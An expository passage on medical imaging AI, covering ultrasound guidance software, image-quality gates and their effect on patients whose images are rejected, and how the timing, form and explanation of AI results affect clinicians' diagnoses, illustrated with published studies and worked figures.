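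Each operator can scan only some of the patients. For example, twelve operators could share 66 patients, with four operators scanning each patient and each operator scanning 22. If the researchers balance the assignments, every pair of operators will have six patients in common. This requires 264 scans, or 44 hours at ten minutes each, compared with 792 scans if every operator scanned every patient. Each patient would be scanned for 40 minutes instead of two hours. The analysis must allow for some operators having harder patients, and it must treat both patients and operators as samples, because 264 scans do not provide as much information as 264 separate patients.

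The same operator should then repeat about a quarter of these scans, preferably on another day and without seeing the first result. The order of patients should vary so that practice and fatigue do not affect the same cases every time. Everyone should use the same machine, settings and software version in the main test. If the hospital owns several machines, a separate test can compare them using the same operators and patients.

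Researchers should save the full video, the chosen frame, the outline and the software's answer. When two operators get different answers, an expert can choose a new frame from each video or redraw the outline, then rerun the software. If a better frame from a novice's video corrects the answer, the problem was the choice of frame. If no frame in the video is suitable, the novice needs help with scanning.

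The results should include:

- for each patient, the diagnosis, the number of operators, and the number of correct, wrong and missing software results
- for each operator, sensitivity and specificity, with their margins of error
- how often two operators received different answers for the same patient, compared with how often one operator did on a repeat scan
- the reader's decision before and after seeing the software's result

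Missing results should be counted separately, because a clinic would still have to decide what to do for those patients. Of the 100 examinations in Copenhagen, two had no recorded software diagnosis, and the researchers could not determine the biopsy advice in ten.

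## Guiding data collection and rejecting poor input

When tests show that the software's diagnosis depends on who held the probe, the manufacturer can improve the input in three ways. It can add software that guides the operator during the scan. It can standardize the scanning protocol, for example as a set pattern of sweeps, so that the operator needs less skill. It can also add a quality gate, a check that accepts, rejects or flags each image before the software gives a diagnosis.

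The choice between live guidance, a fixed protocol and a quality gate depends largely on how easily the operator can correct a bad image. Live guidance suits ultrasound because the picture changes as soon as the probe moves. A fixed protocol suits clinics where staff seldom scan or often leave, as long as they can find the right area from the outside of the body. A quality gate suits photographs and MRI, where the operator takes one image at a time and can safely repeat it. It suits X-rays less well because every repeat exposes the patient to more radiation. The three can also work together.

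### How software guides the probe

Cardiologists examine the heart in standard views, each a slice at a particular angle. The operator holds the ultrasound probe beside the breastbone for parasternal views and near the tip of the heart for apical views. A small tilt or rotation can spoil a view, and a novice who gets a poor one may not know which way to move the probe.

Caption Guidance is a program that gives this advice. The FDA authorised it in 2020, and *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review from October 2026, describes it as the first authorised software to guide medical imaging in real time. Narang, Bae and Hong (2021), in *Utility of a deep-learning algorithm to guide novices to acquire echocardiograms*, explain how it works. To train it, 15 sonographers scanned people of different sizes and with different diseases, while the developers recorded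 more than five million data points on where the probe was and what it showed. Experts added about 500,000 labels that rated the images or suggested a movement. From the live image alone, with no sensor on the probe, the trained network estimates:

- how good the image is for diagnosis
- how far the probe is from its best position and angle
- which movement would improve the image

The operator begins with a diagram of where to place the probe and an example of the view to aim for. A meter on the screen rises as the probe gets closer to the right position. If the software recognises the image, it also gives an instruction, such as to rotate the probe slowly counter-clockwise. The software updates its advice ten times a second. Once the meter has stayed above a threshold for two seconds, the software records a clip automatically.

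An operator who has not reached the threshold after two minutes can save the best clip so far. Operators in the study often did this, and experts judged most of those clips good enough for diagnosis. The developers had set the threshold high so that clips recorded automatically would be reliable. If the software had rejected every clip below the threshold, the clinic would have lost many usable clips.

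Lung ultrasound needs different guidance because the operator explores zones of the chest rather than finding an exact slice. In *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (2025), Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues tested a program that labels landmarks on the live image, such as the shadows of the ribs and the lining of the lung, and rates image quality from the landmarks it detects. It also records a clip when it detects B-lines, bright vertical streaks that can be a sign of fluid in the lungs. A novice can learn what is missing by comparing the labelled picture with the reference image, which isn't possible with a quality meter alone.

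### Guided scans by novices

To find out what guidance adds, researchers need a group of similar operators who scan without it. Chiu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices in Performing Focused Assessment*, recruited 30 nurses, nurse practitioners and emergency medical technicians who had never used ultrasound, and randomly gave half of them guidance. Each operator scanned the same ten healthy people, with three minutes to record a view of the Morison pouch, a space between the liver and right kidney where blood can collect after an injury.

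Three experts rated the 300 scans and found 84% of the guided scans acceptable for clinical use, compared with 68% of the unguided scans. Guided scans took about 14 seconds longer on average, with most of the extra time coming in each operator's first few attempts. The benefit appeared among the nurse practitioners and technicians but was not clear among the registered nurses. With only five guided operators in each profession, that difference may be due to chance.

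The published regression adjusted for the operators' years of work and the body mass of the people they scanned, but apparently not for repeated scans by the same operator. This weakens the evidence somewhat, although random assignment makes the study the fairest comparison here of novices with and without guidance.

Narang and colleagues' study came first and had a more realistic group of patients. Eight nurses each scanned 30 hospital patients with Caption Guidance. A panel of cardiologists found the scans good enough to judge the size and pumping function of the left ventricle, the heart's main chamber, in 98.8% of patients. They could judge the size of the right ventricle in 92.5%, but the vein that returns blood from the lower body in only 57.5%. The nurses improved little between their first ten scans and their last ten, perhaps because their results on the main measures were already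 almost perfect. No nurses scanned without the software, so the study could not separate its effect from that of the training.

Results for the lungs were similarly high. Baloescu and colleagues enrolled 176 people with shortness of breath at four sites, and each had one guided scan and one by an expert without guidance. Expert reviewers rated 98.3% of the guided scans as diagnostic, which was not significantly different from the rate for the experts' unguided scans. Although this was a study of non-experts, four of the 21 guided operators were physicians with lung-ultrasound experience, who made 38 of the scans. Including them hardly affects the result, because even if all three failed guided scans came from the other operators, 135 of those operators' 138 scans (97.8%) were diagnostic.

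Before they scanned patients, those operators had attended a half-hour presentation, practised under supervision for two and a half hours and shown that they could complete an examination on three people. A hospital that installs the software without this training should not expect the same results.

### Guidance in rural Australia

A later study of heart scans outside hospital gave much lower figures. Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, followed ten non-experts (six nurses, two doctors and two Aboriginal health workers) in two rural towns and four remote communities in Australia. They had online lessons, a day of practical training and video help on request. They then used Caption's software to scan 181 people with symptoms or a heart murmur.

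A senior sonographer scored the images. The parasternal views were of diagnostic quality in 72% of patients and the apical views in 55%. Only 81 patients (45%) had good images from both positions. Wright and colleagues conclude that guided scans are better suited to occasional use when no sonographer is available than to routinely replacing sonographers. In a remote community, even a partial scan may be better than none, as long as the clinic recognises that it is partial.

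These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Narang and colleagues. The American panel decided whether it could answer particular questions from a whole set of views, so a good view could make up for a poor one, whereas the Australian sonographer scored the individual views. Still, the rural operators worked far from a heart clinic and most had fewer colleagues to learn from, so a real difference in performance would not be surprising.

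Training may explain some of the variation between studies. Wright and colleagues summarise a study by Mears and colleagues in which 42 operators in a neurological intensive care unit had a ten-minute introduction and usually made two scans each. Depending on the view, between 28% and 53% of the images were interpretable. In another study, by Huang and colleagues, a study coordinator trained for two weeks and obtained images that software could use to measure heart function in 96 of 100 patients. The coordinator's improvement levelled off after 40 to 60 scans. The studies also differed in their patients, and very sick patients are harder to scan, so training can't explain all of the difference in results.

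At first glance, the Australian data also seem to show a learning curve, with the odds of a complete scan nearly three times as high from an operator's eleventh scan onwards. But the two doctors made 110 of the 181 scans, so experience, profession and personal ability were hard to separate. When Wright and colleagues allowed for who had made each scan, neither experience nor profession had a clear effect. A clinic may do better to have one or two capable people do most of the scanning than to train everyone briefly, as Wright and colleagues also suggest.

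In *Real-time guidance by deep learning of experienced operators to improve the standardization*, a 2023 study of 88 patients, guidance also generally brought experienced sonographers' apical views closer to the standard angle. This could matter for CADx because a program trained on standard views may misread an unusual one that a cardiologist would read easily.

### Did better images lead to better diagnoses?

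Most of these studies measured whether experts found the images adequate. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, notes that this is the usual endpoint in research on guidance. An adequate image can still be misinterpreted, so the next step is to compare diagnoses.

Narang and colleagues provide some of the necessary data. Their cardiologists also assessed scans that sonographers had made of the same patients without the software. The table covers patients for whom the cardiologists could make the assessment from both scans, and shows how often a problem visible on the sonographer's scan was also visible on the nurse's.

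| Finding on the sonographer's scan | Patients | Also found on the nurse's scan | Nurse's scan read as normal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Enlarged left ventricle | 27 | 19 | 8 |
| Reduced left ventricular function | 42 | 37 | 5 |
| Enlarged right ventricle | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Enlarged left atrium | 52 | 32 | 18 |
| Fluid around the heart | 3 | 3 | 0 |

There was no majority opinion on the nurse's scans for two of the patients with an enlarged left atrium. For the ventricles, "normal" includes borderline results.

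The two scans agreed on the size of the left ventricle in 95.7% of patients, mostly because 204 of the 232 had a normal or borderline ventricle on the sonographer's scan. Among the 27 with an enlarged ventricle, the nurse's scan missed the enlargement in 30%. Random disagreement probably doesn't explain all of these misses, because it should also have made some ventricles look enlarged on the nurse's scan alone, and only one did. Still, some disagreement is inevitable even when the same sonographer scans twice, and the sonographer's scan is not always right.

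One possible cause is foreshortening, in which the slice misses the true tip of the heart and the chamber looks smaller than it is. A foreshortened image can still be sharp and show all the expected structures. If this was the cause, a check for blur would not have detected it, and software measuring the chamber would have made the same mistake as the cardiologists.

The gap can be wider when software makes the diagnosis. *AI-Assisted Handheld Echocardiography by Nonexpert Operators*, a 2025 review, describes a study by Gallant and colleagues in which intensive-care clinicians with little ultrasound training obtained usable heart views in about 96% of scans. In a separate group of patients, software that estimated the ejection fraction identified only 56–70% of those with a markedly weak heart, although its specificity was 90%. A clinic could act on a positive result from such a program but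 could not use a normal one to rule out heart failure.

This is consistent with the Copenhagen thyroid trial, in which better scanning did not visibly improve S-Detect's answers. Guidance helps diagnosis only when poor images cause the errors. A manufacturer that wants to claim better diagnoses should randomly assign operators to scan with or without guidance, run the same diagnostic software on every scan, and compare the results with a reliable diagnosis. Wright and colleagues' study is part of AGILE-Echo, a randomised trial that aims to establish how well guided scans identify heart disease in remote Australia. That result would be closer to what a clinic needs to know than a measure of image quality.

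### Patients for whom guidance fails

The 2025 review lists obesity, chronic lung disease and mechanical ventilation as the main circumstances in which guided heart scans fail. Ultrasound has to reach the heart and return, but fat weakens it and air in the lungs blocks it. Instructions to move the probe cannot help when no position gives a clear path.

In Narang and colleagues' study, the share of nurses' scans that cardiologists found good enough varied with the question being asked. The table gives these shares by the patient's body mass index (BMI).

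| Assessment | BMI under 25 | BMI 25 to under 30 | BMI 30 or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Left ventricular size | 98.8% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Right ventricular size | 100% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| Tricuspid valve | 97.6% | 81.6% | 69.6% |
| Vein from the lower body | 72.9% | 44.7% | 53.2% |

Obesity made almost no difference to success in assessing the left ventricle but a large difference for the tricuspid valve, on the right side of the heart. A single success rate for obese patients would therefore be misleading. Clinics could let novices use the software for some questions and not for others.

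In the Australian study, larger patients were less likely to have good apical images, and people with high blood pressure were less likely to have good images from either position. The association with high blood pressure remained when Wright and colleagues allowed for sex and body size. High blood pressure does not itself obstruct ultrasound, and the reason for the association is unclear.

Obesity and high blood pressure are linked to these failures and also raise the risk of heart disease, so the software works worst for many of the people who most need a scan. Studies of young or healthy volunteers are unlikely to uncover the problem. In Chiu and colleagues' trial, nobody's BMI was above 27.8.

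### Sweeping the probe in a set pattern

Even with guidance, the operator still has to find a view. In volume sweep imaging, the operator instead passes the probe over a marked-out area in set directions, using external body landmarks, and records everything. People with no ultrasound experience can learn it in a few hours because they do not have to recognise what is on the screen.

Marini, Castaneda and colleagues (2022), in *No sonographer, no radiologist*, combined this method with the breast version of S-Detect. Medical students with less than two hours' training had swept a portable probe over lumps that patients could feel, and experienced sonographers had examined the same lumps with larger machines. The researchers put images from both examinations through S-Detect and analysed 115 lumps.

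S-Detect classified all 20 cancers as "possibly malignant" on the students' images, but with so few cancers the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to about 83%. The published specificity of 86% is harder to apply because it covers only cysts, fibroadenomas (solid benign growths) and lipomas (fatty lumps), while the full data also include abscesses, damaged fat and blocked skin glands. S-Detect agreed with the diagnosis in 71 of the 94 lumps known to be benign or malignant. Since those 71 include all 20 cancers, it classified 51 of the 74 benign lumps correctly, a specificity of 69%. This figure is more useful because a clinic can't exclude abscesses in advance, but it is still uncertain because only 38 of the 115 lumps had a tissue diagnosis.

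S-Detect also gave opposite results for the student's and the sonographer's images of 24 of the 115 lumps (21%). The students' lack of experience is only one possible reason, because the machines differed too.

Experts chose the frames that went into S-Detect, although the title suggests that no specialist took part. The protocol removed one skilled task from the student, but someone else still had to pick the right frame. Marini and colleagues present the work as a pilot for a fully automatic system, which would need software to choose the frames. Ohashi and colleagues' experiment with an artificial hip, described earlier, suggests that software can do this more consistently than people can, although the target was much simpler. Samsung, which makes S-Detect, employed two of the researchers on the breast study, and an independent repeat with automatic frame selection would be more convincing.

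Lumps that patients can feel are also a favourable case, because the student knows where to sweep and a sweep of that area will usually capture the lump. In thyroid screening, the operator would have to sweep the whole gland, and the software or a remote reader would have to find the nodule and distinguish it from inflamed tissue.

A department can fix other parts of a protocol without asking more of the operator. Dias, Barentsz and colleagues (2026), in *Prostate MRI quality improvement*, cite a study of 41 centres in 18 countries where scanners varied widely in how well they met the agreed technical standards. After minor changes to the settings, 97% of the scanners produced images of optimal diagnostic quality. When a machine's settings cause poor images, one correction can help every later patient, whereas each new member of staff has to be trained.

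### A quality gate for heart MRI

Sometimes the operator only discovers the problem after taking the image. In heart MRI, the radiographer plans a slice, records a short film of the beating heart and then decides whether to repeat it. Cheung, Vimalesvaran and colleagues (2024), in *Automating quality control in cardiac magnetic resonance*, trained a program to help with that decision. It scores whether the slice is in the right place and, separately, whether breathing or an irregular heartbeat has spoiled the film. The separate scores are useful because the radiographer has to replan a misplaced slice but may need to change the type of scan to deal with movement.

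In a prototype at the researchers' hospital, the result appeared on the scanner three seconds after the film finished. The patient was still in position, so a repeat would have taken little extra time. In the published demonstration, the program correctly flagged a badly placed slice in a film of one healthy volunteer. This showed that the connection works, but did not test how radiographers would use it on a full list of patients.

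For the accuracy tests, four specialists decided which films a hospital should repeat. The program's AUROC was good, between 0.88 and 0.93, but a clinic also has to choose a cut-off, and the drawbacks become clearer at that point.

In the hardest of the three planning tasks, the view of two heart chambers, sensitivity and specificity were both 80%. Specialists considered 20 of the 128 test films inadequate. The program would catch 16 of these and miss four, but it would also flag about 22 good films, so more than half of its warnings would be unnecessary. The proportion could be higher in ordinary use, because Cheung and colleagues looked for examinations with repeated films to obtain enough bad ones. If only 5% of films were inadequate, the program would flag 40 bad films and 190 good ones in every thousand. Radiographers who repeated every flagged film would waste a lot of time, and those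 who noticed how often the warnings were wrong might stop reading them.

Cheung and colleagues reported the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This index gives equal weight to the rate of missed bad films and the rate of unnecessary warnings. A hospital should choose its own balance between these errors. A strict cut-off makes sense when a repeat takes seconds and the next step is an operation, while a lenient one is better when the image is nearly always good and another attempt would tire a sick patient.

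A gate trained on specialists' opinions can also apply the wrong criterion, because specialists judge whether they could interpret the image themselves. In the aneurysm experiment by Goelz and colleagues, a gate that reproduced the neuroradiologists' ratings would have let through images on which the diagnostic program did worse. Developers should therefore also test whether the program makes more mistakes on the images the gate rejects than on those it accepts. If the error rates are the same, the gate takes up the clinic's time without improving accuracy.

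### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

A check on input quality that seems harmless in a laboratory can become a heavy burden in a clinic. In Thailand, Google tested a deep-learning program that examined photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Nurses took the photographs and, before the program was introduced, assessed each one and sent it to an ophthalmologist for review. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics to find out how local conditions affected the program, the nurses' work and the patients.

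The program rejected photographs that it classed as too poor to grade. Each rejection made more work for the nurse, who had to try again or arrange a referral, and the patient faced a longer visit or another journey. Rejecting them was a reasonable safety measure, since grading a bad photograph may falsely reassure someone who is going blind. But the designers had in effect left the problem of poor photographs to the clinic, which had the least time and equipment to deal with it.

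Nurses might also be unable to make the decision reliably themselves. Beede and colleagues found that nurses' ability to assess the photographs varied, even though most felt comfortable looking for signs of the disease. It might be better to send rejected photographs to an ophthalmologist, who can sometimes recognise serious damage in an imperfect picture. The nurse would then need to call back only patients whose photographs the ophthalmologist could not interpret either.

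More recent systems in other fields let staff continue after a rejection. The lung program tested by Baloescu and colleagues lets an operator who has tried for 60 seconds save the best clip and move on to the next zone. Someone must later decide whether the saved clip is good enough, and the interface should mark it so that nobody mistakes it for one that passed.

The advice for prostate MRI is more detailed. Dias and colleagues recommend that radiologists rate the quality of each examination on a three-point scale. At the lowest rating, radiologists should not give the usual score for suspicion of cancer, and the hospital should generally repeat the scan. If a repeat wouldn't fix the problem, as with distortion from two metal hips, the report should explain the limitation and what staff did to reduce it. Dias and colleagues also point out that a large tumour may be obvious on an otherwise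 inadequate scan, and that a doctor can still direct a biopsy at it. An automatic quality check that hid or blocked such a scan would be dangerous.

### What becomes of the patients the gate rejects

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic photographs 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. The image-quality check rejects the photographs of 200 patients, including 30 with the disease. The software examines the photographs of the remaining 800 and detects the disease in 95% of the 70 who have it, or 66.5 on average. The total number of cases the clinic finds also depends on what it does for the other 200 patients.

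| What happens to the 200 rejected patients | Diseased patients found, out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Nobody follows them up | 66.5 |
| The clinic refers them all and half attend | 81.5 |
| The clinic refers them all and everyone attends | 96.5 |

The table assumes that patients who attend receive a correct diagnosis, and that patients with the disease are as likely to attend as those without it. The software's sensitivity on accepted photographs is 95% in every row, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure to a clinic that was missing a third of its cases.

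In this example, the disease affects 15% of the rejected patients, compared with 8.75% of those whose photographs pass. Such a difference can easily arise in practice, for instance when a cataract clouds the photograph of an older patient who has had diabetes for decades. The clinic should therefore treat "no result" as a reason for concern and not file it with the normal results.

Attendance is often poor. Liu, Gibson and colleagues (2020) studied automated retinal screening in a primary care clinic for low-income patients in an American city. Within a year, 55.4% of referred patients had seen an eye specialist, compared with 18.7% in the past. If rejected patients attended at these rates, the clinic in the example would find 83.1 of its 100 cases at the higher rate and 72.1 at the lower. The comparison with past patients suggests that whatever persuades people to attend can matter as much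 as the software's accuracy, although it does not prove that the screening system caused the improvement.

Would the clinic do better with no gate? It depends on how well the software reads poor photographs. Let *a* be the share of rejected patients who attend and *p* the share of diseased patients whom the software would detect on the photographs that the gate rejects. Then

cases found with the gate = 66.5 + 30*a*

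cases found without it = 66.5 + 30*p*

Rejecting poor photographs increases the number of cases found only if the share of rejected patients who attend (*a*) is greater than the share of cases the software would have found on those photographs (*p*). If the software would have found 60% of these cases and half the rejected patients attend, the clinic would find 84.5 cases without rejection and 81.5 with it.

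However, some patients with a suspicious result will also not attend. If 80% attend, 0.8 × 84.5, or 67.6, diseased patients reach a specialist without the gate, and 0.8 × 66.5 + 15, or 68.2, reach one with it. The two policies are then almost equal in benefit, but the gate sends more healthy people for examinations because it refers all 170 healthy patients whose photographs it rejected. A clinic can't choose sensibly between the policies until it has measured both attendance and the software's performance on rejected photographs.

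A third possibility is to take another photograph while the patient is there. Suppose that this succeeds for 60% of the rejected patients, whether or not they have the disease. The software then sees another 18 diseased patients and finds 17.1 of them. If half of the remaining 12 attend elsewhere, the clinic finds

66.5 + 17.1 + 6 = 89.6

of its 100 cases, and refers 80 patients for lack of a usable photograph instead of 200. The benefit comes from repeating the photograph before the patient leaves. It disappears if the result comes back the next day, so a slow internet connection can undo much of the value of a good gate.

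### Running the gate in a clinic

When the interface rejects an image, it should show the operator what to change. A nurse can only guess how to respond to "image quality insufficient", but "the lower edge is too dark" suggests moving the camera or dimming the room. The interface should also limit the number of attempts. After two or three failures, another photograph is less likely to help, so the screen should offer the next step, such as sending the image to a specialist or booking an appointment.

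Someone has to be responsible for every patient without a result. Writing a referral letter is not enough if nobody checks whether the patient went to the appointment. In a small clinic, a nurse could keep a list of patients whose input was rejected and remove each name only when a specialist has recorded a diagnosis.

The clinic should count rejections by operator, machine and type of patient. If one nurse has far more rejections than the others, training or a different camera setting may help. If all the operators have trouble with the same group, such as patients with cataracts or obesity, the clinic needs another kind of examination for that group. These records would also help a hospital meet its legal duties over input data. A low rejection rate is not a sufficient goal, because staff can achieve it by lowering the quality threshold or by not photographing patients whose images they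 expect to be rejected. The count should therefore start from everyone due for screening.

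## Deciding when and how to show the result

Once an image has passed the quality gate, the designer has to decide when and in what form the reader sees the software's result. These choices can change the final diagnosis even when the image and the model stay the same. The result can appear before the reader looks at the case, together with the image, or after the reader has recorded a judgement, in which case the software acts as a second reader.

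Showing the result early may draw attention to a faint finding, and the clinician only has to go through the image once. But it also encourages anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Using the software as a second reader avoids this because the clinician has already formed an independent opinion. To benefit from the software, however, the clinician then has to abandon a recorded answer, which people are often reluctant to do.

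### With the image or after a first reading

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two times for showing radiologists a program's results. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The program scored each finding from 0 to 100% and flagged those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw these results along with the image. The other eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis, which they could then revise. The study is a few years old and its patients were dogs, but the readers were specialists doing their usual work. Most earlier experiments on the order had used lay people.

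| Measure | Result shown with the image | Result shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reader marked a flagged finding as present | 71% | 65% |
| Reader correct when the software was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Reader correct when the software was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per image | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |

*For findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.

Readers who saw the result at once followed the software more, whether it was right or wrong. If *q* is the share of results that are right, showing them at once produces more correct answers when

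2*q* > 4(1 − *q*), or *q* > 2/3

This program was correct on 94% of all findings, so it easily met that standard. However, the differences in the table are small and could be due to chance. Most findings were also absent from most dogs, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of missed disease. When the software was right, readers who saw its result at once missed 11% of the findings that were present, compared with 8% for the other group.

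The second group hardly used the software. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those on which they disagreed with the program, even though the program was more accurate. Recording an answer first protected them from some bad advice but also kept them from taking good advice.

The provisional diagnosis did not seem to add any time. But the fastest reader averaged about a minute per image and the slowest over six, so a study of this size could have missed a difference of more than a minute.

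### A second reader for collapsed lungs

Emergency doctors changed their minds much more often in a study of pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, surveyed 231 doctors in Turkey, about half of them general practitioners. Each looked at 20 real chest X-rays online. Ten showed a pneumothorax confirmed by CT, and five of those were subtle. For each X-ray, the doctor first said whether a pneumothorax was present. The doctor then saw the software's version, which had a coloured box and a score if the software had found a pneumothorax, and said whether to order a CT scan.

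On the subtle cases, doctors initially answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. After the alert, they ordered a CT scan in 211 of those cases (62%). Cırıl and colleagues report that the share of subtle cases "captured" rose from 54.8% to 85.0%, but this 30-point gain overstates the improvement because the researchers counted a CT order as a capture only after the alert. Of the 1,155 initial answers, 183 were "not sure, I would order a CT", and these were not counted. The researchers also counted every initial "yes" as a capture whatever the doctor did next, so the figure could not fall. The clearer gain is 18 points, from the 211 answers that changed from "no" to a CT order.

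Many of the answers are hard to interpret because the doctor's two answers contradicted each other in 30.2% of cases. This happened partly because the survey had no option for "the software made me decide to order a CT". CT orders across all 20 X-rays rose from 8.1% to 26.7% with the contradictory answers included, and from 11.5% to 16.7% without them. No group saw the software's result first, so the study cannot show which order is better. The researchers also used only X-rays that the software had read correctly, so they did not test whether doctors would follow a wrong alert.

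These doctors may have responded to many more alerts than the veterinary radiologists because a pneumothorax can be fatal and many of the doctors were inexperienced. It may also matter that the doctors could keep their opinion and order a test, whereas the radiologists had to reverse a diagnosis. If so, when the software disagrees with a reader, it might be better to offer a way to settle the disagreement, such as a second view or a colleague's opinion, than to ask whether the reader wants to change the answer. A trial could compare the two approaches. Some breast-screening software limits interruptions by prompting readers only when they are about to dismiss a very suspicious image.

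A third experiment is too small to show whether delaying the predictions helps. *DIAGLINK* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model interviews the patient and then gives the physician three possible diagnoses. Twelve physicians used it with 12 volunteers who acted as patients. One version showed the predictions immediately, and the other showed them only after the physician had confirmed a diagnosis. The physician's first choice was correct in 9 of 12 cases with the immediate version and 10 of 12 with the delayed one. The delayed version took an average of 9.8 minutes, compared with 7.8 for the immediate one.

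Zhou and colleagues conclude that the system has no noticeable anchoring effect, but they had only 12 pairs of results. Even if the immediate version had turned five right answers into wrong ones and corrected none, the difference would not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result therefore offers little reassurance to a hospital worried about anchoring.

### A label, a score or a list

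A label such as "possibly malignant" is quick to read but doesn't show how close the case was to the cut-off. Fogliato and colleagues could measure the effect of such a label because their program used a cut-off of 60% to flag a finding and showed the score whether or not it flagged one.

| Program's score for the finding | Marked present by readers who saw results at once | Marked present by readers who answered first |
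|---|---:|---:|
| 55–59%, no flag | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, flag | 48% | 40% |

Some increase is natural, since findings with higher scores may be easier to see. The rate rose by 15 points in the second group, who had mostly made up their minds before they saw any flags, and by 28 points in the first group. The flag itself therefore seems to account for about 13 points of the first group's increase, even though the readers could see the scores, which were nearly the same on either side of the cut-off.

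A designer could remove the flag and show only the score, but then the reader has to know what the score means. A score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the nodules that score 70% are malignant. Like a predictive value, a calibrated score holds only where the disease is about as common. Suppose that a program is calibrated where half the nodules are malignant. A score of 70% then corresponds to odds of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33 to 1. In a clinic where only 5% are malignant, the odds are

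2.33 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) = 0.123

which is a chance of about 11%. A reader there who takes the 70% literally would be badly wrong. Some scores are not probabilities at all. In DiagLink, a language model rates each diagnosis from 0 to 10, and the screen shows the result as a relative likelihood. It would be safer to tell the reader how many of the clinic's earlier patients with a similar score had the disease, once the clinic has enough of them.

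For a patient with symptoms, the software can list several diagnoses. A longer list is more likely to contain the right one, but each extra entry adds less. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical conversations, with real patients at a clinic in Boston. AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 55 of 98 cases, its first three included it in 73, and its first seven in 88. The second and third entries added an average of nine cases each, and the next four added about four each. A physician has to think about every entry and may order tests for some.

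These figures may overstate the software's accuracy. The patients' physicians could read AMIE's list before making a diagnosis, and in 52 of the 98 cases no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. A physician who adopted AMIE's suggestion in one of those cases would have made the suggestion look correct.

A list can also keep the physician from considering other diagnoses. One DiagLink patient had scarring of the lungs caused by nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic she took every night but could not name. The system suggested three other lung diseases, and the physician submitted the same three. Zhou and colleagues consider the outcome acceptable because the system also advised a CT scan and a check of the antibiotic's name, which would have led to the right answer. That is a fair defence of the advice, but the physician's identical list is also what anchoring would look like. A simple remedy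 would be an empty line at the end of the list where the physician has to enter another possibility or write "none".

Other designers could copy one feature of DiagLink's screen. The length of each bar shows how likely the diagnosis is, and the intensity of the bar's colour shows how serious it would be to miss that diagnosis. Physicians often need to rule out a dangerous disease that is not the most likely one, and a list ranked by likelihood alone puts that disease near the bottom.

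### Explaining the result

An explanation should help the reader decide whether to accept a particular result. A saliency map, for example, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model. If it highlights the ink beside a mole, the dermatologist has a good reason to reject the result. But a map centred on the right nodule doesn't show that the model classified the nodule correctly, and the reader may mistake it for further evidence of cancer. Other programs report a measurement that clinicians already use and can check against the image, such as the proportions of the optic nerve head in glaucoma.

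Sujan's *1.2.1 Considering human-machine interaction*, part of University of York guidance on AI in healthcare, recommends explanations that users can query, to reduce automation bias and support trust. Those aims can conflict. For example, if an explanation raised the share of the software's correct answers that readers accept from 90% to 95%, and the share of its wrong answers they accept from 60% to 70%, it would make the software more persuasive without making readers better at telling when it is wrong.

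When explanations fail to help, a common reply is that engineers designed them without consulting the people who would use them. Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *Explainable Medical Imaging AI Needs Human-Centered Design*. They regard transparency as a relationship between an algorithm and its user, so the same explanation may be clear to a programmer and useless to a radiologist. They reviewed 68 studies of "transparent" models for medical images, published up to July 2021. None reported studying users' needs before building the model. Only 30 said who the users would be, and only three tested the explanation with them.

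Chen and colleagues propose that designers state how well they know their users, on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, they have made no inquiries. At level 1, they have asked users once, such as in a survey. At level 2, they rely on public evidence such as clinical guidelines. At level 3, users have repeatedly tried the design and the team has revised it. A buyer could ask a manufacturer for the same information.

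The review makes a strong case that researchers had neglected users, but it does not establish that designing explanations with users protects readers from wrong answers. Working with users may produce explanations that they like and believe, which is harmful when the software is wrong. DiagLink's developers consulted two medical experts throughout, and physicians gave its usability good ratings. However, the comparison system that lacked its reasoning display also lacked its automatic history-taking, so the effect of the explanation cannot be isolated.

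Users may also want less explanation than designers expect. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten physicians before building a screen for reviewing AMIE's work. When other physicians used the screen, many of their edits shortened AMIE's notes, for example by deleting its justification for the diagnoses. They may have found the justification useful while deciding but too long for the record. If so, the screen could show the explanation on request and leave it out of the note.

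To settle the question, researchers would need to randomly assign readers to see an explanation or not, include some deliberately wrong results, and count how many correct and incorrect results each group accepts.

### Warning the reader and handing over

Software sometimes has to warn the clinician not to rely on it. The University of York's *1.2.1 Considering human-machine interaction*, a separate page from Sujan's York page of the same title, divides this kind of handover into four decisions: when to hand over, to whom, what to hand over, and how. Its example is an automatic insulin pump in intensive care. When the pump predicts that it will lose control of the patient's blood sugar, it sounds an alarm for the nurse to take over. The nurse can then see the reason for the alarm, what the pump has done so far and what it predicts will happen.

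A thyroid program needs different answers to the same four questions. It should hand over the case while the patient is still on the couch, to the operator if another frame might help or to a specialist if the nodule itself is the problem. The handover should include the frame, the outline and the reason for doubt. The warning should replace the result, because a reader who sees "possibly benign" next to a small warning may remember only the result.

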